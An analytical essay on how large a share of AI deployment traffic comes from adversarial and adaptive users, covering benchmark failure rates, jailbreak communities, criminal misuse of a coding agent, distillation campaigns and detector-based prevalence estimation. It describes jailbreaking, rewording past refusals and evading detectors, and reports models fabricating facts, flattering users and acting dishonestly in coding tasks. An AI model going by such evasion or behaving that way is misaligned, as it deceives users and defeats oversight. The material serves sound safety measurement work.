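# Adversarial and adaptive users in AI deployment traffic: how large a share they are, and why the share is hard to fix

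## What does it mean that some deployment traffic is adversarial?

Deployment traffic is everything real users send to a released AI system, in single messages, conversations, and sessions where the system works as an agent, such as by browsing the web or writing code. Most users want an answer or a finished task, but a few want the system to break its rules or fail. The adversarial share is the fraction of deployment traffic that these few users and the programs they run produce. Some of them write jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a model to do what its safeguards are designed to prevent.

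Developers care about this fraction because they want to predict, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave in use. Most of their safety tests don't measure this directly. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe the usual test prompts as hand-written, synthetic or adversarial, and warn that they can be narrow and unrepresentative. A model that gives a forbidden answer to one in five of these prompts will not do so to one in five users. To estimate the rate in use from the test result, a developer has to know how common such prompts are among everything users send.

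### Failure rates on prompts picked for failure

OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" are a good example, because the company has described how it chose them. They first appeared in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports OpenAI's safety tests of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code. OpenAI's older test set was no longer informative, because ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in six of the set's eight categories. On the new set, the agent's scores ranged from 0.803 for threatening harassment to 0.989 for extremism, where 1 would mean no unsafe output.

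OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI built the new set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The 0.803 therefore does not mean that a fifth of the relevant ChatGPT conversations went wrong. The card describes the conversations as representative of *challenging* examples from production and adds that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's early description was easy to misread because it called the set "conversations representative of production data", though it also said that the set was designed to be more challenging than the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated both statements a month later.

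OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carries the same warning and extends it to other tests. Its test of factual errors uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its test of deception in coding uses tasks that OpenAI selected because they might bring out dishonesty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find and report its weaknesses.

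Picking prompts this way also biases comparisons against older models, whose bad scores come partly from having been the target. GPT-6 Astra's predecessors refused a fixed set of jailbreaks less often than it did. OpenAI notes that this was to be expected, since attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models.

Hard tests are still useful, because a set on which every model scores 1.000 can't distinguish between them, and failures too rare to turn up in a sample of ordinary traffic have to be provoked. But failure rates on hard tests can be far higher than in ordinary use. For harassment, GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the challenging prompts. In the same system card, OpenAI replayed recent ordinary conversations with the new model and estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves a failure rate of about 0.047%. The rate on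 the challenging prompts was about 450 times as high.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) later compared GPT-5.4's test results with the rates they measured in ChatGPT traffic after release. The last column below shows the test rate divided by the traffic rate.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Ratio |
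| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

The table shows that no single divisor would convert the Production Benchmarks' test failure rates into rates in use, because the ratio between them varies by category. Sexual content has the lowest test failure rate of the top three rows and the highest rate in use. In the last two rows, the test produced no failures, so dividing would give an estimate of zero, yet real users did get those failures. OpenAI does use a single divisor for its fairness evaluation, which looks for harmful stereotypes in answers to users with typically male or female names. Because the prompts are about ten times harder than normal traffic, OpenAI divides the score by 10 before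 reporting it.

### The weighted average

The usual way to connect the two kinds of number is to divide traffic into groups, or strata, estimate a failure rate for each, and average the rates according to how common each group is. With two strata:

r = w·r_a + (1 − w)·r_b

Here r is the overall failure rate, which the developer wants to forecast. The prevalence weight w is the fraction of traffic that is adversarial, r_a is the failure rate within that traffic, and r_b is the failure rate within the rest.

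Estimating r_a requires a fair sample of adversarial traffic, including the attempts that failed. The score on the Production Benchmarks, a hard test set, is not a good estimate, because OpenAI picked those conversations for how badly models had handled them, whoever the user was. Some of the users may have been hostile and others merely unlucky in their phrasing. Many hostile messages are also probably crude ones that any recent model refuses, and a test set chosen this way would tend to leave them out.

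To apply the formula to a hypothetical case, suppose that 0.5% of messages are adversarial and that the model fails on 20% of those and 0.01% of ordinary messages. Out of 100,000 messages, the 500 adversarial ones produce 100 failures and the other 99,500 produce about 10. The overall failure rate is about 0.11%, and adversarial messages account for about 91% of the failures.

If both failure rates stay the same and only the weight changes, r falls to about 0.03% when w is 0.1% and rises to about 0.41% when w is 2%. The forecast varies almost fourteenfold, though the model is the same in all three cases. A developer might well be unable to tell which of the three weights is right, since at least 98% of messages are ordinary under each.

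Adversarial traffic produces half of all failures when w is roughly r_b divided by r_a, which in this example is 0.05%, or one message in two thousand. Above that point, it produces most failures, and an error in w causes a nearly proportional error in r. Better safety training for ordinary conversations lowers this point. If r_b fell tenfold and r_a stayed the same, one adversarial message in twenty thousand would account for half the failures.

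### Failures that ordinary prompts also cause

The formula can also be written as r = r_b + w·(r_a − r_b). If the model fails about as often with ordinary users as with hostile ones, r_a − r_b is close to zero, so the weight w has almost no effect on r.

For fabricated facts, the rate in adversarial traffic (r_a) is probably close to the rate in other traffic (r_b). Williams and colleagues use the term for answers in which a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is not. They found 322.3 of these per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, the highest rate among the 20 kinds of misbehavior they tracked and about five times the rate for harassment. A user can get one without attacking the model, simply by asking a question it cannot answer. Their rate is for traffic as a whole, so the closeness of r_a and r_b is an inference from the nature of the failure. Suppose,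 again with invented numbers, that r_b is 0.32% and r_a is 0.40%. Raising the adversarial share (w) from 0.1% to 2% then raises the overall rate (r) from 0.320% to 0.322%, a difference too small to affect any decision about a release.

Factual mistakes are even more common. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, shows that on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking contained at least one major false claim, compared with 22.0% from o3, the model it replaced. At rates like these, a model could fail on every prompt from a stratum that makes up half a percent of traffic, and those failures would still be only a small part of the total.

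A test set can track real use fairly well when the failure it measures is one that friendly users set off. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, is such a failure. OpenAI scored it on a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic, and the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of 64%. In early trials on live traffic, the drop was 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

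So uncertainty about the adversarial share is a much bigger problem for forecasts of disallowed content and deliberate misuse than for forecasts of error and flattery.

### Who counts as adversarial, and what to count

Estimating w requires first deciding which traffic to count. A user is adversarial if they aim to make the system break its rules or fail, and adaptive if they change their next attempt in light of the last response. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak found online and leaves after a refusal is adversarial but not adaptive. A novelist who is refused a murder scene and rewords the request until the model writes it is adaptive but means no harm.

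OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports a separate jailbreak evaluation for each kind of attack. One uses a fixed list of prompts, and the other uses attackers that probe the model, read its replies and adjust over several turns. The model passes the second evaluation at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The failure rate for an adaptive user therefore depends on how many times the user is willing to try, so no single rate can stand in for r_a.

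Intent also differs from outcome. Most jailbreak attempts against a well-defended model fail but still count as adversarial traffic, and an innocent question can get a harmful answer. The formula uses both, since w depends on what users intend, while r_a and r_b measure what the model produces. Intent is much harder to observe. With GPT-5, OpenAI adopted a safety training method called safe-completions, which judges whether the output is safe instead of sorting requests into well-meant and malicious. OpenAI explains that a request in biology or cybersecurity may be harmless to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail, whoever is asking. A developer can train a model this way without determining what users intend, but estimating w still requires judging their intent.

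Sometimes no single message reveals a user's adversarial intent. The GPT-6 Astra card describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which, as OpenAI explains, the user's purpose typically becomes clear only from the whole exchange. Such a conversation adds one to a count of adversarial conversations but might add nothing to a count of adversarial messages.

A definition of the adversarial share must therefore specify the unit being counted, which could be messages, conversations, sessions, accounts or organisations. In an invented example, five of 1,000 accounts are hostile. Each ordinary account sends 20 messages in 4 conversations, while each hostile account is more persistent and sends 200 messages in 10 conversations. The adversarial share is then 0.5% of accounts, about 1.2% of conversations and about 4.8% of messages. Multiplying the share of accounts by a failure rate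 per message would underestimate the hostile users' failures almost tenfold.

Failure rates also depend on the unit being counted. In OpenAI's factuality chart, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's individual claims were wrong, against 12.7% of o3's, and 4.8% of its responses had a major error, against 22.0% of o3's. o3's error rate is therefore nearly three times as high as the newer model's when counted by claim, and more than four times as high when counted by response. In the GPT-5.4 card, the standard tests score only the final response in a conversation, while the tests that simulate conversations about mental health score every response. Williams and colleagues report failures per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply from the model, so a weight applied to their figures would also have to be a share of turns.

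### What a fixed weight takes for granted

A developer who forecasts the next model's failures by putting a single number for w into the formula assumes, among other things, that w is known. Often it isn't known even roughly, because a detector has to find the adversarial messages, and when they are rare, its false alarms can outnumber its correct detections.

Developers can do without w by drawing conversations from past traffic at random, as Williams and colleagues did. Every kind of user then appears in about the right proportion, and nobody has to classify them. But random sampling is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of 1 million. For such cases they suggest stratified sampling, in which the developer deliberately draws more of the risky conversations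 and afterwards corrects for having done so. The correction depends on how common those conversations are in real traffic, so developers still need the weight for the failures that worry them most.

The other assumption is that w stays the same when the model changes. Williams and colleagues caution that new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons, among other things, can shift patterns of use. OpenAI names drift in traffic as a limit on the estimates in the GPT-5.4 card. These changes might come with any model, but adversarial users could also react to the new model itself, by giving up or trying harder.

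In the earlier invented case, w is 0.5% and r_a is 20%. If a new model halves r_a to 10%, a developer using the old weight will forecast that the overall failure rate will fall from 0.11% to about 0.06%. But if the release attracts enough people who want to test the new defences that w doubles to 1%, the rate will stay at 0.11%.

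## Who are the adversarial and adaptive users?

Adversarial users range from a teenager trying to make a chatbot swear to a spy agency's hackers. They differ in what they want, how long they persist and what traces they leave in a developer's logs. The table roughly sorts these users and also includes people who reword a refused request, many of whom may mean no harm. One person can fit several rows within a few hours.

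| Group | Usual motive | Persistence | Visible trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People testing for fun | Curiosity, amusement, something to post | Minutes to an afternoon | Odd requests among ordinary ones |
| Users who reword after a refusal | The answer they first asked for | Varies | Similar messages in a row |
| Members of jailbreak-sharing communities | Refused content, credit from others | Most post once, a few for months | Text that also appears in public |
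| Hobbyist and paid red-teamers | Finding and reporting weaknesses | Hours, or longer if paid | Often the same text as a jailbreaker's |
| Criminals and state-linked operators | Money, espionage, influence | Weeks or months | Technical work, often through a coding agent |
| Campaigns that copy a model | Training data for a rival model | Up to millions of messages | Patterns across many accounts |

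### Hobbyists and paid red-teamers

The evidence on motives comes mostly from interviews. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems with the owner's permission) and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

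Most of them attacked models in their spare time, out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about the harm the models might do. Some did it for a living or hoped to. Many also mentioned the credit they got online, and one recalled a post that about 100,000 people had seen. Most of the non-professionals said they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it.

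None of the 28 claimed to be exclusively adversarial. They also used the models to learn about new subjects, play games and look for a sweet potato fries recipe. A keen jailbreaker may therefore send mostly ordinary messages, and a developer who counted every message from that person's account as adversarial would overestimate the adversarial share of messages.

Inie and colleagues define red-teaming as non-malicious, but this partly reflects whom they interviewed. Their participants attacked models openly, and the researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes. The study also can't show how common each motive is. The researchers mostly avoided giving counts because they wanted to map the activity, not measure it, and someone who tried one jailbreak and told nobody was unlikely to be in the sample.

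Paid red-teamers are hard to tell apart from hobbyists by what they write. Inie and colleagues found that even professionals relied on Twitter to build their collections of attacks. A paid tester who copies a prompt from Twitter sends the model the same text as the hobbyist who posted it.

Failures with these users may also matter less. The authors remark that someone who goads a model for twenty turns to get a toxic reply probably won't be shocked by it, although private information that leaks after twenty turns is still a serious problem. A forecast that only counts failures gives that toxic reply the same weight as an insult to someone who asked for help with homework.

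### Jailbreak-sharing communities

One interviewee estimated that the whole active scene on Twitter was a dozen people at most, but a year later there were hundreds of accounts to study. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly from users' tags.

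Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) posted exactly one. But 28 of the 803 (3.5%) kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each, or roughly 250 posts in total. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

The study's 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, the prompts in these small clusters came from two accounts over 42 days, while those in the larger clusters came from 24 accounts over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread and vary a prompt once it proves effective, and that other prompts soon disappear.

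These figures all cover people who post jailbreaks, but far more people may use them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts in the collection had posted a jailbreak there. Presumably some of the other members only read the posts, while others copied a prompt and tried it. Reddit has no record of the copying, but the developer has one because the same text arrives from many accounts.

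A developer can search its logs for public jailbreaks, but this misses the ones people keep private. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One cluster of jailbreak prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the prompts Shen and colleagues collected, but this figure doesn't measure the adversarial share of deployment traffic. They deliberately included several forums and websites that existed to share jailbreaks. People also post almost none of what they type into a chatbot, and what they do post is unlikely to be typical.

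### Users who reword after a refusal

People also try again without help from a community. Inie and colleagues describe a user study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people from different backgrounds attempted jailbreaks. Participants without specific training in computing or language models could jailbreak the models effectively, though those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. This is evidence of what people can do when they set out to break a model, but not of how many ordinary users try again after a refusal or how soon they give up.

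Shen and colleagues found that small changes in wording raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks from 0.477 to as much as 0.857 on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. They tested known jailbreaks on an older model, so the numbers don't carry over to ordinary questions or current models. But if a model's refusals depend on phrasing, a user who just wants an answer can get past a refusal by rewording the question, without intending to bypass a safeguard.

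Researchers could use chat logs to measure how users respond to refusals. They would take every conversation that contains a refusal and classify what the user does next: leave, change the subject, explain the purpose of the question, or reword the request. Even in a careful count, a user who starts again in a new conversation or from a second account would look like two people, one who gave up and another who had just arrived. The logs also don't show whether a user's explanation is true.

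Researchers can label conversations by their content instead of judging intent, but those labels don't measure whether a user is adversarial. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) labelled conversations by how toxic the user's and the model's messages were. Under that rule, an ordinary user who gets angry and swears at the model can count as an unsuccessful jailbreaker, while a polite attacker counts as normal. The paper also found that the conversations it labelled as jailbreaks were hardly more complex than the rest, so complexity would be of little use in telling the groups apart.

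### Criminals and state-linked operators

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail about this group. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical of misuse.

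*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, analyses a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of the tactics and techniques that cyberattackers use, which gave them 13,873 observations. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Four in five had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a developer who measured the adversarial share only in chat conversations would miss much of this group's activity.

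Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They conclude that such users are becoming more numerous and more dangerous, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. The percentages are some evidence of greater danger, but they don't establish that the number of users grew, because a percentage can rise while the total falls.

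A sample of banned accounts can't give the adversarial share of traffic either. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to map, so the 832 are only some of the banned accounts, and the bans leave out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. Dividing 832 by the number of Claude accounts in use that year would give, at best, a lower limit on the malicious share of accounts, and would not measure the share of messages.

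The users who escaped may well include some of the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues report that the highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the type and number of their techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same data, puts the average at about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. The espionage group stood out because its software let Claude carry out most of an attack without human help. A detector that scored messages one at a time could easily miss that.

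### Campaigns that copy a model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

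Later campaigns were bigger. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports on a letter in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 accounts between April and June 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic named seven labs in September and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which may include the earlier 29 million.

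All these counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which bases the February ones on IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence. The company also has a reason to stress the scale of the campaigns, since it has been urging Congress to respond with export controls (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

The people running these campaigns break Anthropic's rules about who may use Claude and for what, but unlike jailbreakers, they want Claude to work as well as possible, because a refusal or a wrong answer is bad training data. Osmonbekov describes the exchanges as innocuous. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is a request for a careful data analysis. It became suspicious only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

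The operators also hid their requests among other people's. Anthropic describes a reseller of access to Claude that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The company later accused Chinese labs of sending their own customers' prompts to Claude and passing off the answers as their own, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Such a prompt might be an everyday question from someone who doesn't know that Claude is answering it. The message is ordinary, but the account sending it is part of an organised campaign, so whether it belongs in the adversarial share depends on whether the developer is counting messages or accounts.

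A few organisations control all this traffic, so it can change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new defences had cut the data these campaigns collected by around 90 to 99 percent. The number of messages may have fallen by less, since a campaign can keep sending requests that no longer yield useful data.

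### When a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing

In cybersecurity, the text of a request often doesn't show whether it is adversarial. A company's own engineer and a criminal might both ask Claude to look for a way into the same server. Anthropic now routes the riskier requests of this kind through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend systems continue to use Claude for their work. Anthropic therefore needs information about the user that isn't in the request.

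Even knowing a user's identity may not be enough to tell whether they are adversarial. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. In another case, an attacker used an API key stolen from a victim for about three weeks. An API key is a credential that identifies a paying customer's software, so the developer's records would have attributed that traffic to a legitimate customer.

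Some dangerous requests don't come from attackers. Guru and colleagues imagine a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Their risk score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so that such a case would still score high even though the user's malicious intent is effectively zero.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests with the same wording, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers. A detector that uses only the text must flag all of them or none, so it will count either 1,000 adversarial requests or zero when the true number is 50. If the model answers every request, it helps 50 attackers, and the developer can't tell which answers went to them. Training the model to refuse all these requests would stop the attackers but also turn away the 950 defenders.

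### What this does to a model with two groups

The weighted average uses a single failure rate, r_a, for all adversarial traffic. If that traffic comes from several groups, r_a is itself an average:

r_a = (w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + …) / (w_1 + w_2 + …)

Here w_1 is the first group's share of all traffic and r_1 is its failure rate, and so on for the other groups. The shares sum to w. r_a changes with the mix of groups, even if w stays the same.

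In an invented example, 500 of 100,000 messages are adversarial, so the adversarial share, w, is 0.5%. Casual testers send 450 of them and succeed 5% of the time, while persistent attackers send the other 50 and succeed 60% of the time. The adversarial messages produce about 53 failures, so their failure rate, r_a, is 10.5%. If persistent attackers instead send 150 of the 500 and casual testers send 350, w is still 0.5%, but failures rise to about 108 and r_a rises to 21.5%. A developer who tracked only w would miss this increase.

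Adaptive users who mean no harm cause a similar problem for r_b, the failure rate in the rest of the traffic, because r_b depends partly on how many of them try again after a refusal.

Distillation can cause a bigger error, because people may disagree about whether it counts as adversarial. In the earlier hypothetical case, 500 of 100,000 messages are adversarial and fail 20% of the time, while the rest fail 0.01% of the time. Adding 1,000 distillation messages, which produce disallowed content as rarely as ordinary ones, leaves the overall failure rate at about 0.11%. If the developer counts the new messages as adversarial, w rises to about 1.5% and r_a falls to about 6.7%, and the formula still gives the right answer. But if one team counts them when it estimates w, and another team leaves them out when it measures r_a, the developer will multiply 1.5% by 20%, add about 0.01% for the other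 messages, and forecast a failure rate of about 0.31%, nearly three times the actual rate.

The formula also leaves out the main harm of distillation, which is that a competitor gets a copy of the model's abilities. Each answer may be exactly what the model should give an ordinary customer, so a test that grades responses one at a time will find nothing wrong. To include this harm in a forecast, a developer would have to count campaigns or linked groups of accounts and estimate a separate weight and failure rate for them.

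## How can a developer estimate a small adversarial share?

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a developer usually starts with a detector, such as a small classifier or a language model given written instructions, that flags suspicious traffic. The fraction flagged, called the flag rate, is easy to measure. But it can be several times higher or lower than the adversarial share, because the detector flags some ordinary conversations and misses some adversarial ones.

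### Correcting the flag rate

To correct a flag rate, a developer needs two numbers about the detector. Its sensitivity is the fraction of adversarial conversations that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of ordinary conversations that it wrongly flags. If w is the adversarial share, the flag rate q is

q = sensitivity·w + FPR·(1 − w)

The first term counts the correct flags and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for w gives

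w = (q − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that it fails when the detector's sensitivity equals its false positive rate. Such a detector flags hostile and ordinary users equally often, so its flags carry no information.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of conversations, with 80% sensitivity and a 0.8% false positive rate. Then the adversarial share w is 0.2% divided by 79.2%, or about 0.25%. The flag rate is about four times the adversarial share, and only about a fifth of the flags are correct. The next table holds the flag rate and sensitivity fixed and varies the false positive rate.

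| False positive rate | Estimated adversarial share | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6% | 0.50% | 40% |
| 0.8% | 0.25% | 20% |
| 0.9% | 0.13% | 10% |
| 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The detector wrongly flags 6 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations in the first row and 9 in the third, a small difference between detectors that changes the estimated share fourfold. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise from 0.25% to 0.34%, and it would double only if the sensitivity fell to about 40%.

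In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's system for measuring rule-breaking content and reach the same conclusion about rare violations in general. If 0.1% of items break a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Missed violations, by contrast, lower the measured rate only by the fraction missed.

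To measure a false positive rate, people have to confirm that a set of conversations is ordinary and count how many the detector flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that this measurement leaves in the corrected estimate. They wrote it for language models that grade answers, but it works for any yes-or-no detector. Suppose the developer has run the detector on a million conversations and tested it on 200 known adversarial conversations and 5,000 known ordinary ones. The 95% range for w runs from zero to about 0.57%, and about 99% of the variance comes from the false positive rate. With 30,000 known ordinary conversations, the range narrows to between 0.12% and 0.38%. More adversarial examples would hardly narrow it further, so Dobi and colleagues set the size of their validation samples by the number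 of harmless items.

Researchers who apply the correction to language models often have far fewer labels than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 known dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the model reported fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. A share can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign that the estimated false positive rate is too high or too rough, and rounding the estimate up to zero hides that sign from the developer.

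Medical researchers had the same problem in 2020, when a study in Santa Clara County, California, tested residents for antibodies to Covid-19. About 1.5% tested positive, and the test's measured false positive rate was 0.5%, based on only two false positives in the validation data. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the estimated probability distribution for the infection rate had a second peak at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also concluded that the data alone could not rule out zero, although common sense did in a county of about two million people. A developer can likewise assume that a chatbot has some hostile users, but can't use that assumption to determine whether their share is 0.1% or 0.5%.

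No formula can recover a share from a flag rate of zero when the detector misses most of what it should catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked conversations with AI agents handling transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The researchers concluded that a near-zero rate from such a checker does not indicate how common the failures are.

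The correction also requires the two error rates to be the same in real traffic as in the labelled set. The share of adversarial conversations can differ between the two. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate remains unbiased when it does, while estimates from some newer methods do not. But the ordinary conversations in the labelled set must resemble those that users have. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with a résumé, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A person assembling a test set by hand would probably omit the last of these. Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing their validation items at random from the stream they want to measure.

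A new model may also require new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse one set of labels across several models only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for all of them. A detector that reads whole conversations also reads the model's replies, so a new refusal style could change the detector's error rates even if users behaved the same way. Attackers may also learn what the detector looks for and change their behavior, which can lower its sensitivity.

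### Auditing both flagged and unflagged traffic

A developer can have reviewers read separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, then scale up each result to the size of its group, instead of relying on error rates from a separate test set. In this invented example, a detector has flagged 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations.

| Group | Conversations | Audited | Found adversarial | Estimated total | 95% range |
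| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,700 to 2,400 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 2 | about 400 | 50 to 1,400 |

The estimate is about 2,400 adversarial conversations, or 0.24% of the total, with a range of roughly 1,900 to 3,500. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, even though it accounts for only a sixth of the estimate and reviewers labeled ten times as many conversations in it as in the flagged group. Each adversarial conversation they find in the unflagged group represents 198, compared with 20 in the flagged group. If they had found three in the unflagged group instead of two, the estimate would have risen by about 200.

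The developer can narrow this range by auditing more unflagged conversations. Finding 8 in 20,000 would give the same estimate of about 400 for that group, but with a range of 170 to 780. Skipping the unflagged group would save most of the labelling, but the resulting estimate of 2,000 would be only a lower limit because it would exclude everything the detector missed.

The detector still helps narrow the estimate. If reviewers read 5,500 conversations drawn at random from all the traffic, they would expect to find about 13 adversarial ones, which gives a range of roughly 1,300 to 4,000 adversarial conversations. With the same number of labels, the two-part audit gives a range a little over half as wide.

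The audit also measures the detector's error rates on real traffic. In the example, the detector caught about 2,000 of 2,400 adversarial conversations, so its sensitivity was about 83%. But because the number it missed is uncertain, the sensitivity could be from about 58% to 98%. The false positive rate is known much more precisely, at about 0.8%. If attackers later learn to avoid the detector, more of their conversations will go unflagged, but reviewers will still have a known chance of finding them. The estimated adversarial share will stay correct on average, but its range will get wider.

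Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They gave each item a risk score, sampled higher-scoring items more often, and corrected for this by weighting each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. When they made the scores much worse at separating violations from harmless items, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the 95% range widened by 63%. In production at Pinterest, sampling by score raised the fraction of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

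They also found that the sample can favor risky items too heavily. At the strongest setting they tried, 20% of the sampled items were violations, compared with 1.9% at the moderate setting, but the range was 2.9 times as wide. Violations with low risk scores had almost no chance of selection, so any that were selected had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

### How social media companies measure rule-breaking content

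Social media companies have for years published estimates of what they call prevalence, based on random samples. Facebook (2019) describes sampling content that people have seen and labeling it to estimate how much violated the company's rules. The company samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The estimate includes violations that no detector flagged and no user reported.

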